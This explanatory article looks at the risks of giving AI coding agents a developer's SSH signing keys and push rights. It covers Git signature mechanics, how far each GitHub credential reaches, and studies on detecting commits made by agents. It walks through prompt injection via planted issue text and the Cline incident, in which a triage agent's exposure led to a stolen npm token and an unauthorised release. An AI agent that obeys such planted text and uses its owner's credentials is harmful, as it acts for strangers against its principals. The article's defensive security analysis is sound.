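# Giving AI agents SSH signing keys and commit rights: the risks and the reasons to withhold them

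## What do an SSH key, a commit signature and commit rights each allow?

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and uses Git with little or no step-by-step direction. Git is the program most software developers use to record the history of their code. It stores that history in a repository, and teams usually keep a shared copy on a hosting site such as GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. A developer who starts a coding agent on a laptop where Git is already set up may, without deciding to, let it do whatever the developer can do from the terminal, including connecting to the hosting site, signing work in the developer's name and changing repositories that other people depend on.

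Different credentials and settings control SSH access, commit signing and commit rights, and a developer can grant one while withholding another. People confuse them largely because the same private SSH key often serves for several of them.

### What a commit records

A commit is a snapshot of a project with a few lines of text attached. In the sample shown in Git's manual page on signature formats, one line identifies the snapshot (the "tree") and another identifies the commit before it (the "parent"). Two more lines give the author and the committer, each with a name, an email address and a time, and a free-text message follows. The author wrote the change, and the committer added it to the repository. In everyday work they are usually the same person.

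Git takes the author's and committer's names and email addresses from its settings. According to Git's documentation, the user writes these values and can set different ones for each repository. If the user leaves them blank, Git tries by default to guess them. Git doesn't verify them, so anyone can create a commit whose author line shows a stranger's name and address. A coding agent that runs Git on a developer's machine will normally write the developer's name because the configuration file contains it.

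### How SSH signing works

Commit signatures are meant to close that gap. SSH (Secure Shell) is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Each user has a pair of keys, keeps the private key, and gives the public key to any server that needs it. The user can sign data with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check that signature but cannot forge another. SSH uses such signatures for logins. Since version 2.34, Git can use the same keys to sign commits, so developers can avoid GPG, an older system that takes more work. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* says SSH signatures are the simplest to generate.

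Setting up commit signing takes a few minutes. *Verifying Git Commits* (2025), a guide for analysts from The Strategy Unit, gives one command to create the key pair and four more lines to change Git's settings. Two of those lines tell Git to sign every new commit and tag (a label that projects often use to mark a release). Git then automatically signs any commit that a program makes under those settings, provided the key is unlocked.

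To sign a commit with an SSH key, Git writes the text of the unsigned commit to a temporary file. It then starts ssh-keygen, the key tool that comes with OpenSSH, and passes it the file, the signing key and the word "git". ssh-keygen writes a signature to a second file, and Git copies the signature into the commit as another header line. Git's code for these steps is all in *gpg-interface.c*, the source file that handles signatures.

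What ssh-keygen does in between is the subject of a draft internet standard by Kinne, Miller and Josefsson (2026), in *Lightweight Secure Shell (SSH) Signature Format*, which restates OpenSSH's existing protocol notes. The tool first hashes the commit text, which means that it reduces the text to a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. It then puts some fixed labels in front of the fingerprint and signs the whole string:

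$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\texttt{SSHSIG} \,\|\, \text{namespace} \,\|\, \text{reserved} \,\|\, \text{hash name} \,\|\, H(m)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the commit text, $H$ is the hash function (SHA-256 or SHA-512), $sk$ is the private key, and $\|$ means "followed by". The namespace is "git", and the reserved field leaves room for future additions. The tree and parent lines in $m$ are hashes, so one signature covers the entire snapshot and identifies the exact history behind it.

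The labels stop a signature made for one purpose from passing as another kind. No SSH login message begins with the letters SSHSIG, so nobody can replay a commit signature as a login. The namespace separates other kinds of signature, so one made for "git" fails if a program checks it as a signed document. But the labels don't restrict what the key can sign. Anyone who can submit a login challenge or a commit to the key can get a valid signature for it.

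A program can sign with an SSH key without reading the key file. Many developers load their keys into an SSH agent, a background program (unrelated to AI agents) that holds private keys and signs on request without revealing them. According to Patchwork's *ssh signing*, an archived record of the patch that brought SSH signing to Git, a user may give Git only the public key, in which case the private key has to be available through the SSH agent. If a developer hides the key file from a coding agent but leaves the SSH agent within its reach, the coding agent can't copy the key but can still use it to sign commits and log in.

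Checking a signature requires the signer's public key, and the signature itself contains a copy. Kinne and colleagues advise verifiers to treat that copy as untrusted input, since anyone can generate a new key pair and include the public key in a signature. The verifier therefore needs its own list of trusted keys. On a developer's machine this is the "allowed signers" file, which pairs email addresses with public keys, according to Git's documentation. Git uses ssh-keygen to check whether the key is on the list and, if it is, to run the full check, which also uses a file of revoked keys if the developer keeps one. If the key is not on the list, ssh-keygen may still report a good signature, in which case Git shows the report but fails the verification.

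A project can also keep the list inside the repository, so that only people who already hold a listed key can add another. This assumes the project would trust everyone who can use a listed key to admit new signers, an assumption worth revisiting before a coding agent can use one.

Git does not compare the signer with the name on the commit. The sample commit in Git's manual lists A U Thor as the author and C O Mitter as the committer, but its good signature is from Eris Discordia. GPG also prints the warning "There is no indication that the signature belongs to the owner."

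Hosting sites tie keys to accounts instead. GitHub checks an SSH signature against the public keys that account holders have uploaded for signing, and The Strategy Unit points out that it does not recognise a developer's signatures until the developer uploads a key. GitHub marks a commit "Verified" if its signature passes and "Unverified" if it fails. By default it does not mark unsigned commits, so an unsigned commit with a false author line carries no warning. A user can turn on vigilant mode, which marks unsigned commits in that user's name as "Unverified". It also marks a commit "Partially verified" if the signature is valid but the author uses vigilant mode and is not the committer. GitHub explains that the signature in such a case "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author".

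GitHub signs commits made through its web interface with its own key and marks them Verified, so a login to the account can be enough to get that badge without a developer's key.

### Pushing, signing, merging and publishing

Four powers are in play, and only two of them live in an SSH key.

An SSH authentication key proves to a server who is connecting. A person or program can use it to pull code and, if the account has write permission, push new commits. An access token, a secret string that carries certain permissions at a service, allows the same operations over HTTPS. An SSH key works only for Git operations. Opening a pull request (a proposal that maintainers review and merge a change) requires GitHub's website or programming interface, which take a login or a token.

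Someone with only a developer's signing key could create commits that pass verification but could not push them. An authentication key alone allows pushing commits but not signing them, and if the repository's administrators require signatures on a branch, GitHub blocks unsigned commits there.

An account's permission to merge into the main branch, from which a project normally builds its releases, depends on its role in the repository and on branch protection, not on any key. Branch protection is the set of server-side rules on what must happen before a branch can change. Without such rules, anyone who can push can also merge. GitHub's *Managing personal access tokens* offers a token template called "Update code and open a pull request", whose description begins "Write code and push it to main!" Merging can also remove a commit's signature. If a maintainer chooses GitHub's "rebase and merge"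 option, GitHub creates modified copies of the commits, which it cannot sign on the committer's behalf because it does not have the committer's private key.

Publishing a release to a package registry such as npm, from which JavaScript developers install most of their libraries, requires a credential that the registry accepts, and npm does not accept a GitHub SSH key. But projects often leave publishing to a workflow rather than to a person. A workflow is an automated job that GitHub runs according to a file in the repository, and if it publishes whenever a new tag or commit arrives, a push can be enough to publish a release. GitHub has a separate permission for writing to workflow files. The template just mentioned includes that permission, with a note advising users to remove it if they don't need it.

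GitHub lets a developer register an SSH key for authentication, signing, or both, and many guides suggest reusing an existing key. This is convenient and adds little risk for a person working alone, but sharing that key with a coding agent gives it both powers. A coding agent given the key to push a branch can also make commits that GitHub will mark as Verified in the developer's name, and one given it only to sign commits can also read every private repository that the account can read. Using two key pairs separates these powers, and GitHub sets no limit on the number of signing keys per account. But if both pairs are in the same SSH agent, a program that can reach the SSH agent can use either.

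### How far each credential reaches on GitHub

Which credential to give an agent depends mostly on how much each one can access. The following summary draws on GitHub's reference list of credential types, *Managing deploy keys* and GitHub's token documentation.

| Credential | Belongs to | Repositories | Finer limits | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal SSH key | User account | All that the account can reach | None beyond the account's own rights | Until deleted; GitHub removes it after a year without use |
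| Deploy key | One repository | That repository | Read-only unless an administrator allows writing | No expiry |
| Classic personal access token | User account | All that the account can reach | Broad scopes | Long-lived; GitHub removes it after a year without use |
| Fine-grained personal access token | User account | Chosen repositories of one owner, plus reading of all public ones | Separate permissions for code, pull requests, workflows and much else | Up to a year, or no expiry |
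| App installation token | An app that the owner has installed | Chosen repositories | Separate permissions | One hour |

A coding agent on a laptop is more likely to find the developer's personal SSH key than any other credential, and of the five, this key is the least limited to particular repositories. If a developer has an employer, two side projects and maintainer status on a popular library, the same key reaches the repositories for all of them. Organisations that enforce single sign-on can require authorisation before a key works on their repositories, and can withdraw it later, but this does not protect the developer's own repositories.

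A deploy key is a cautious option when it is confined to one repository and set to read-only. With write access, GitHub says, it can do what an organisation member with admin access can do. It has no expiry date, usually has no passphrase, and keeps working after its creator leaves the repository. GitHub gives large customers bulk actions for emergencies, such as deleting all user keys at once, but these don't affect deploy keys. GitHub recommends using an app instead of a deploy key.

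Fine-grained tokens are the most precise way for individuals to give their own tools access. A token can be limited to writing code in one repository, and it can never do more than its owner could. Two permissions, "Git SSH keys" and "SSH signing keys", are riskier than their names suggest. Write access to these lets the holder register new keys on the account, so a narrow token can be used to create a broad credential. GitHub warns that any SSH keys created by a fine-grained token continue to work after an organisation's owner revokes the token.

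Fine-grained tokens do not yet work for contributing to a public repository the user is not a member of, or to a repository where the user is an outside collaborator. A single token also cannot span several organisations. For the first two cases, GitHub points users to the classic token, which gives access to every repository in their organisations as well as their personal ones. These limits affect much ordinary open-source work, so the narrower token is least useful to the people most exposed to strangers' code. GitHub says it intends to close these gaps.

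App installation tokens avoid most of these problems. They don't belong to a person, they give access only to the repositories and permissions that the installation grants, and they expire within an hour, even if leaked. However, someone has to create the app and write the code that requests a fresh token each time. Someone also has to guard the app's private key, a long-lived secret used to request new tokens, but it can be kept where the coding agent cannot reach it.

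### What happens to the badge when a key is revoked

Developers replace keys, lose them, and sometimes have them stolen. GitHub has changed its rule on what happens then to commits that already have the Verified badge. Under the rule in GitHub's *Improved verification of historic Git commit signatures* (2022), commits stayed Verified after their GPG key expired or its owner revoked it, unless the owner revoked it because it was compromised.

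GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) announced a simpler rule. GitHub now checks a signature once, when the commit is pushed, and stores the result in a record that nobody can edit. The commit keeps its Verified badge throughout the repository and its forks even if the developer later revokes the key or leaves the organisation. The current documentation makes no exception for theft. If a signing key leaks on Monday, someone with write access uses it for a push on Tuesday, and the developer revokes it on Wednesday, Tuesday's commits stay Verified. Revocation only prevents new commits from earning the badge.

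There is a decent argument for keeping commits marked Verified after their signing key is removed, since otherwise every routine key change would turn years of legitimate commits Unverified. GitHub also records when it checked each signature, and an investigator can compare that time with the time of a leak. This is better evidence than the date in the commit, which comes from the committer's own machine. Still, anyone cleaning up after a key is stolen has to work from those timestamps, because the badge doesn't distinguish legitimate commits from malicious ones.

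Other software treats signatures differently after a key is deleted or revoked. Atlassian's *Use SSH keys to sign commits* lists a deleted or revoked key among the reasons why Bitbucket shows a commit as Unverified. Git on a developer's own machine is stricter still. Once a key is in the revocation file, Git shows every signature by it as invalid, no matter when the developer made it, so the same commit can be Verified on GitHub and invalid in a colleague's terminal. Git also accepts start and end dates for a key, but its source code reads the time of signing from the committer line, which the signer controls, so the dates suit planned replacement better than theft.

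### What a signature leaves open

A valid commit signature shows that someone or something with access to a particular private key signed exactly this commit. GitHub says its marks on signed commits let others "be confident that the changes come from a trusted source", but the marks give no information about the changes themselves. The signing tool works on a fingerprint of the commit, so it would treat a security hole and its repair the same way. A signature also doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code, because Git normally signs at the moment of committing, which in most projects is before anyone else has seen it.

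A commit signature also does not show who wrote the code. On a machine with automatic signing and an unlocked key, a commit the developer wrote by hand gets the same kind of signature as one a coding agent made while the developer was away, and the signature format has no field to record the difference.

The similarly named Signed-off-by line is plain text in the commit message by which a person certifies the right to submit the code, usually under the Developer Certificate of Origin. For example, the patch in *ssh signing* (Stelzer, 2021) that documented SSH signing for Git's users bears the line "Signed-off-by: Fabian Stelzer" and an email address. Anyone could type such a line, so a sign-off is trivial to fake, and a coding agent needs no key to add one. A commit signature is practically impossible to forge without access to the key, but it is not a statement about legal rights.

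Programs have long used developers' keys, but most do only what their code specifies. A coding agent also acts on what it reads, much of which is written by strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and library documentation. In a prompt injection, someone places text in this material that the agent follows as an instruction. Security researchers call an agent tricked in this way a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The signature on the resulting commit verifies because the right key made it, and the server accepts the push because the account has permission.

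## What does a signature mean when an agent uses the developer's key?

A commit signature shows that a private key was used, but readers of a project's history have usually inferred more from it. The key sat on one person's laptop, and unless someone had stolen it, only that person used it. In practice, a Verified commit from a colleague's key therefore meant that the colleague had made the change or at least approved it.

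Once a coding agent can use the developer's key, a valid signature still rules out anyone without access to the key, but it no longer distinguishes the developer's own work from the agent's. The name on the commit doesn't distinguish them either. *From AI Coding Agents to Engineering Provenance and Human Responsibility* (2026), a blog post that includes the heading "Git identity is not agent identity", points out that agents increasingly work through normal developer accounts.

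### One suspicious commit

Suppose Maya maintains a login library, and a user reports that it accepts expired certificates. A commit dated 02:14 the previous Thursday caused the bug by removing a date check. The commit has Maya's name and a Verified badge, but she doesn't remember the change. She often leaves a coding agent running overnight with access to her SSH agent.

The signature shows an investigator that Maya's key signed exactly this snapshot and the history behind it. GitHub's stored record gives a more trustworthy time than the laptop's 02:14. Neither shows which program requested the signature or whether anyone had read the change.

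The host's push log can also show which account pushed the commits, when, and perhaps from what network address. An unfamiliar address would suggest a stolen key. If the address belongs to Maya's home network, the push could have come from Maya, her agent or any other software on the laptop. The log also doesn't show who wrote the commits. If Maya pushed her branch in the morning, she may have included commits that her agent made overnight.

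The agent's session log, if the tool keeps one, is the most useful record of how the commit was made. It can contain Maya's request, the files and web pages the agent read, the commands it ran and any approvals she gave. But the log is often stored on the same laptop, where a program running with Maya's permissions may be able to change or delete it. A standard commit signature also doesn't link the commit to a session.

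| What happened | Signature | Push log | Session log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya wrote the change by hand | Valid | Her account, usual address | No matching commit |
| The agent made it at her request | Valid | Her account, usual address | Her request, then the commit |
| The agent followed text planted in a bug report | Valid | Her account, usual address | The planted text, then the commit |
| Malicious software on the laptop used her key | Valid | Her account, usual address | No matching commit |
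| A thief used a copied key elsewhere | Valid | Her account, perhaps an unfamiliar address | No matching commit |

The signature is the same in every row. Only a complete session log can distinguish the agent's commits from the others. None of the three records can distinguish Maya from malicious software on her laptop, a weakness that predates coding agents. Even if the log shows that she asked the agent to "tidy up the certificate code", it doesn't show whether she would have accepted losing the date check.

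These records also last for different lengths of time. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) sorts workflow records into those that stay in the repository with no stated expiry, those in logs that the vendor keeps for a stated period, and those tied to a single session or run. In Maya's case, the most informative record is likely to disappear first.

### Why the developer is left exposed

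Maya will probably have to answer for the commit under her contract with the agent's provider, whatever the investigator concludes. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared fourteen policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that providers typically give users rights in the output and make them responsible for its correctness, its legality and the consequences of using it. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's terms put use at the user's own risk and cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. The user's responsibility does not change with how much the agent did by itself.

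The terms require a check, but a developer who made one may have no record to prove it. Farrag and Saber read 121 archived items, including product documentation for four coding agents and eighteen policy documents from seven providers, and found no record in a repository or log that would show the user had carried out the required check. Claims of absence like this one are easy to get wrong, and when other readers re-tested eight from the study, they refuted five. The result is safest read as "none found in these documents", and it comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

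The accountability argument for withholding the key starts with Maya being unable to credibly disown the commit or vouch for it. She can say her agent made it, but a developer who had planted the flaw would say the same, and the signature gives no reason to believe her. She can't vouch for it because she never saw it. Her key also signs everything automatically, so her signature on a commit she studied for an hour is no better evidence of her approval than her signature on this one.

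A participant in *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, raised the same worry about agents that run the commit command themselves: "does the human contributor even know and understand what is committed under their name?" Farrag and Saber connect the problem to Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control.

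If the agent can't reach the signing key, its commits stay unsigned until Maya acts. She can read the changes and make the final commit herself. Her signature will then record something she did, though it won't prove that she read carefully, since many people approve things they have only skimmed. The Linux kernel project similarly reserves the Signed-off-by line for people.

### Did signed commits mean much before?

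The argument so far assumes that a developer's signature was worth protecting. The programmer Glyph rejected that assumption in *Unsigned Commits* (2024), before coding agents were in wide use. Glyph holds that a signature should change how some software behaves. On GitHub, the usual effect is a green badge. Developers who sign by default are therefore making a permanent statement without knowing what it means.

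Glyph compares this with HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Browsers once let users click past security warnings, so the protection did little for most people. From 2016 browser makers began to enforce it, which forced site owners to fix their sites. Git can't do the same, because important software already contains billions of unsigned commits that nobody can sign retroactively, and tools will have to keep accepting them. Any future rule would therefore have to attach new consequences to signed commits, and people who signed years earlier would not have known what they were agreeing to. In one of Glyph's examples, a developer signs a one-line typo fix on top of someone else's unsigned work, and a later tool treats that signature as covering all the code underneath.

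If Glyph is right, Maya's signature never showed much, so there is some reason to think she loses nothing by sharing her key. A project that ignores signatures loses little when an agent starts making them.

But some projects do act on signatures. Where administrators have set GitHub to block unsigned commits, access to the key helps determine what gets in. Glyph allows for a few specialised workflows of this kind. Signatures can also help people spot impersonation. OpenZiti, an open-source networking project, says it uses verified commits partly because vigilant mode puts a visual warning on commits that fail verification. Signatures still help with this when an agent has the key, because a stranger without the key can't get the badge. But the badge no longer shows that a commit came from Maya rather than her agent.

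Glyph's worry about unknown future liability is stronger when an agent signs. *Unsigned Commits* opens with a joke about a machine that signs every document on your desk in case one of them needs it. A coding agent that signs automatically is close to that machine, but it also writes the documents. GitHub has since made verification more permanent by keeping its records after a key is revoked. Glyph concedes that the essay exaggerates the dangers and that the verification badge will probably remain the only visible difference. Even so, someone who accepts the essay's reasoning should want fewer signatures without a purpose, which is a reason to keep the key away from the agent.

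### If you launched it, do you own it?

Another objection accepts that signatures matter but holds that the developer's signature is the right one for an agent's work. The blog post *Your AI Is Not Your Co-Author* treats AI as a tool that can't answer for its actions. When a financial analysis tool causes a bad trade, people hold its user accountable and, to some extent, its makers. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't be listed as a co-author, and the developer who starts it should take responsibility for its output. Similarly, a participant in the Python thread argued that someone who isn't comfortable submitting a change as their own probably can't assert, as contributor licence agreements require, that they have the right to submit it.

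This is a sound default rule for assigning blame. The agent can't compensate anyone, and a developer who could escape responsibility by blaming it would have little reason to supervise it. The terms Treude examined rest on the same view. But Treude notes that they treat delegating a task as simply using a tool, which fits close supervision better than long unsupervised runs.

Knowing that Maya is accountable also doesn't help an investigator find out what happened. Her employer may hold her responsible for the missing date check in every row of the table except perhaps the theft, but it still needs to know which row applies, because the response depends on it. If malicious software used the key, the laptop needs cleaning. If the agent followed planted text, someone has to look for other repositories in which it read the same text.

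Owning the output doesn't require giving the agent a key either. A developer who reads an agent's change and then signs it personally takes fuller ownership of it than one whose laptop signed it overnight. Automatic signing is also in some tension with the ownership view, because OpenAI's terms, as Treude reports, forbid users to represent output as human-generated when it was not. It is unclear whether a personal signature on an undisclosed agent commit counts as such a representation, so a developer may want to avoid the risk.

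### How often agents leave a trace

All this would matter less if people could reliably identify agents' commits afterwards. That is easy when the tool labels them, for example with a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line in the commit message. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 active GitHub projects for such labels and for the configuration files that coding agents use. Their data run from January 2025 to 21 February 2026.

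Robbes and colleagues found signs of agent files in 15,467 projects, or 12.08%. Only 61.03% of those projects also had commits that their rules could link to an agent. Of the 112,551 projects without signs of agent files, 11.51% had such commits. Counting projects with either kind of evidence gives a conservative adoption rate of 22.20%. For a higher estimate, they assumed that linked commits also identify only 61.03% of the agent-using projects without agent files, which raises the total to 28.66%. They call this a very rough approximation.

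Some of the 39% of projects with agent files but no visible agent commits may have tried an agent and dropped it. Others may use one constantly without leaving a mark. OpenAI's Codex did not add itself as a co-author, other tools let users turn off the co-author line, and some developers let the agent write code but make the commits themselves. Robbes and colleagues saw people go to considerable lengths to remove the traces, for example with an automated job that stripped Codex's labels from pull requests. These percentages count projects, so they don't show what share of agents' commits carry a mark. When a mark is present, it is fairly dependable. In a manual check of 399 flagged commits, the team found 370 clear cases of agent use and 8 false alarms, with most of the rest borderline.

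### Can anyone identify the rest?

Researchers have tried to recognise agents by their habits instead. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (January 2026), Ghaleb trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It used 41 features, such as the length of commit messages and how a change was spread over files. Ghaleb tested the classifier on each fifth of the pull requests in turn, training it on the other four fifths each time.

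The classifier identified the agent behind each pull request with an overall F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision (for Cursor, the share of pull requests labeled "Cursor" that are Cursor's) with recall (the share of Cursor's pull requests that the classifier labels "Cursor"). The overall score matches an average weighted by the number of pull requests. Codex scored 99% and supplied 65% of the pull requests. Weighting the five agents equally gives about 89%. Recall was 57% for Claude Code, which had only 458 pull requests.

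Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use such models to flag likely AI-generated pull requests. However, every pull request in the experiment came from one of the five agents, so the classifier was never tested on telling agents' pull requests from people's.

In August, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and removed the agents' names, links and co-author lines. On samples with equal numbers from people and agents, the new system separated the two with an F1 of 0.89. The score for identifying Claude Code fell from 0.72 to 0.45 once those marks were removed. This means that much of the earlier success had depended on Claude Code identifying itself. Ghaleb also found explicit signs of AI use in 334 of the pull requests labelled as human, about 5%.

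In October, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Agent or Human?*. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories, including older human commits for comparison. They labelled the agents' commits by their marks, then hid the marks and tested whether detectors could tell agent commits from human ones. They tested the detectors on repositories not used in training and kept agents' commits at their actual share, 5.9%.

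The best detector scored a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human commit about 86% of the time (an AUC of 0.859, where 0.5 is guessing). But when it flagged individual commits, its precision was 0.332, so about two of every three flagged commits were labeled as human commits.

The low precision follows largely from how rare agent commits are. If $r$ is recall, $f$ is the share of human commits the detector wrongly flags, and $\pi$ is the agents' share of all commits, then

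$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The detector's recall was 0.497. Together with its precision, this implies that $f$, the share of human commits it wrongly flagged, was about 0.063. In 10,000 commits, 590 would be by agents, and the detector would catch about 293 of them. It would also flag about 590 of the 9,410 human commits. If the sample were split evenly between agent and human commits, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.89.

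A weighted score can hide this. The same detector had a weighted F1 of 0.919 on the full test set because humans wrote most of the commits and it classified most of those correctly. Horikawa and colleagues therefore argue that detection studies should report precision at the real share of agent commits.

The 97.2% and the 0.332 are therefore compatible. Ghaleb's January classifier chose among five known agents, while the October detectors had to find a few agent commits among many human ones. A pull request also contains more information than a single commit. The January paper doesn't describe removing the agents' marks, and it didn't keep training and test repositories separate. Codex, the largest group in January and among the easiest to recognise, was missing from the October data because the team's labelling rules couldn't identify its commits.

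Agents that a detector has not seen in training are even harder to detect. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the AUC of the previously best detector, which uses the words in messages and code, fell to 0.524, barely better than guessing. A detector that relied more on message length and the size of the change reached 0.702, but at the threshold chosen on known agents it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Performance also varied over time. A detector trained in June 2025 and never retrained ranked Copilot's commits with an AUC of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026.

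Most of the signal came from the agents' commit messages. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. The length-based detector's AUC dropped to 0.543 when Claude Code's commits were compared with human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month. A user or vendor can easily change message length, and human messages have been getting longer.

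In the October figures, "human" means only that a commit carried no recognised mark, so some of the apparent false alarms may be undisclosed agent work. Horikawa and colleagues don't know in which direction such errors bias their results. They also tested commits whose marks they had hidden themselves, but developers who choose not to disclose an agent may use it differently.

A detector's flag on Maya's commit would therefore justify a second look, but it would be poor evidence of who wrote the commit. Horikawa and colleagues advise toolmakers to record an agent's involvement at commit time, in a form that survives later editing and merging, such as signed metadata. Giving the agent its own key is one way to do that.

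## How can outsiders turn an agent's repository access against its owner?

The missing date check in Maya's library could have started with a bug report. Anyone with a free GitHub account can file one on most public repositories. A stranger who did so would have no key and no permission to change her code. But Maya's AI agent can sign and push through her SSH agent, so a successful prompt injection in the report would let the stranger use her access.

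Pull requests and comments carry the same risk. A private repository has fewer outside authors, but an agent working on one may still read web pages.

### Why planted text can work as an instruction

Programmers have faced a similar problem with databases for nearly thirty years. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

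In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model receives the developer's request and a stranger's bug report as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to the real request or by marking which text comes from outside. David C doubts that either will ever fully solve the problem, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The practical advice is to assume that whoever controls the text can use every tool the agent has.

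In the comments on *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a notice on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, one reader expected someone to solve the problem by inventing a model that keeps instructions and data apart. Another replied that the danger comes from the software around the model, which turns its output into actions. On that view, a better model would help, but developers can already limit which actions that software carries out.

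### Why a key the agent can't copy is still at risk

An SSH agent never reveals the private key, but that doesn't solve this problem. Miller's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, the internet standard for these programs, describes the exchange. A program requests a list of the SSH agent's keys, chooses one and sends the data to be signed, and the SSH agent returns a signature. The signing request has fields for the key, the data and some technical options, but none for the reason or for who wanted the signature. A request that began in a planted bug report therefore looks the same as one that began with Maya.

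The SSH agent also normally accepts requests from the coding agent. Programs usually reach it through a socket, a local connection point that only the current user can open. The manual page reproduced in linuxguist's *ssh-agent* warns that the socket is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user", and a coding agent that Maya starts from her terminal normally runs as Maya. Some SSH agents filter requests. According to OpenBSD's *ssh-agent*, the program by default stops certain hardware keys from signing what might be website logins, but it allows the SSH logins and ssh-keygen signatures that an attacker needs to push code and sign commits.

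Miller's standard includes two optional limits. A developer can have the SSH agent delete a key after a set time, which shortens the period of risk but doesn't help while the coding agent is working. The developer can also require confirmation for every use of the key. That would have blocked the 02:14 commit, because Maya was asleep. Confirmation protects her less when she is at her desk, because Git's signing tool sends the SSH agent only a fingerprint of the commit. The confirmation window can't show her the change, and if she has just asked for a commit, she will probably approve the request.

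Making the key impossible to copy still helps, because an attacker can't use it from another computer and loses access when the agent's session ends. But one push may be enough to cause harm, particularly in a project that publishes a release whenever new code arrives. A credential proxy, which holds the credential outside the agent's environment, has the same limitation, because an attacker who controls the agent can still make any request the proxy permits.

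### How an issue-sorting agent exposed Cline's release credentials

The best-documented case involves Cline, an open-source coding agent installed as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow to sort new GitHub issues. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), each new issue started Anthropic's language model Claude through a ready-made package called Claude Code Action. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while analysing it.

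The workflow's GitHub token was fairly narrow: it allowed reading the code and editing issues, but not pushing. A maintainer who checked only the token would have found little to object to. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, also examined the tools. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions, and Claude could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages, although it needed almost none of these abilities to read an issue and attach a label.

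An attacker could have reached the release credentials through a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps for a repository so that workflows don't have to download them again. Cline's nightly release workflow took software libraries from this cache and had the credentials for publishing new versions. The issue-sorting workflow could write to the same cache, although nobody had set it up to use one. Someone who controlled Claude could therefore have left altered files there, and the release workflow would later have run them with access to the publishing credentials.

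These credentials were for nightly builds, which are early test versions, but an attacker could use them to publish an update to all of Cline's users. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and npm ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for test versions and regular ones.

Cline had withheld commit rights from its issue-sorting agent, and its later audit found no unauthorised commits on the main branch. But an attacker could still reach the release credentials through the agent's shell access and the shared cache, without changing the source code.

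### Why the stolen token still worked

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up by email and direct message, the last time on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. According to Rizwan, Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes.

Khan published details of the weakness before it was repaired, which can help attackers, but someone may already have found it. Several of Cline's nightly release runs had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, and the failures matched the traces left by a testing tool that Khan had released. He couldn't tell whether another researcher or a criminal was responsible.

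Removing the workflow closed one way to steal credentials but didn't disable those already stolen, because npm accepts a stolen token as long as it is valid. Cline meant to revoke the exposed npm token, but the team deleted the wrong one. They then checked npm's token page for the organisation, saw no active tokens, and assumed they had finished, but the page didn't list the exposed token.

Cline had a second chance to notice the problem after an anonymous sender told Khan on 10 February that they held working credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token.

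At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory, Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated, a warning not to use it, at 11:30 a.m. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before the deprecation.

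StepSecurity, the security company that published Likhith's report, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The release came from an ordinary npm account instead of the automated GitHub workflow that had published earlier versions, and it lacked a provenance attestation, a cryptographic record that links a package to the source code and workflow that produced it. npm still distributed the package. Plate (2026), in *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, observes that the long-lived token apparently let the attacker bypass the trusted publishing process that Cline had set up. The missing attestation protected only people whose software checked for it, which is also Glyph's complaint about commit signatures.

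### How much harm the release did, and what remains unproven

Apart from its version number, the unauthorised version differed from the previous one only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, when a developer installed it. Rizwan calls this payload benign, and the advisory has a severity rating of "low". Likhith considers it dangerous because OpenClaw can run commands with broad permissions and keeps running in the background after Cline is removed. An LWN reader objected that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a language model. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a database of malicious packages, lists the release as containing malicious code.

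Cline's description of the practical harm as low seems fair, but only because whoever published the release chose a mild payload. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same mechanism could have delivered a program that steals passwords and keys. The headline that LWN repeated from another blog counts the 4,000 downloads as "developer machines", but automated build systems also download packages, and one machine can download the same package several times.

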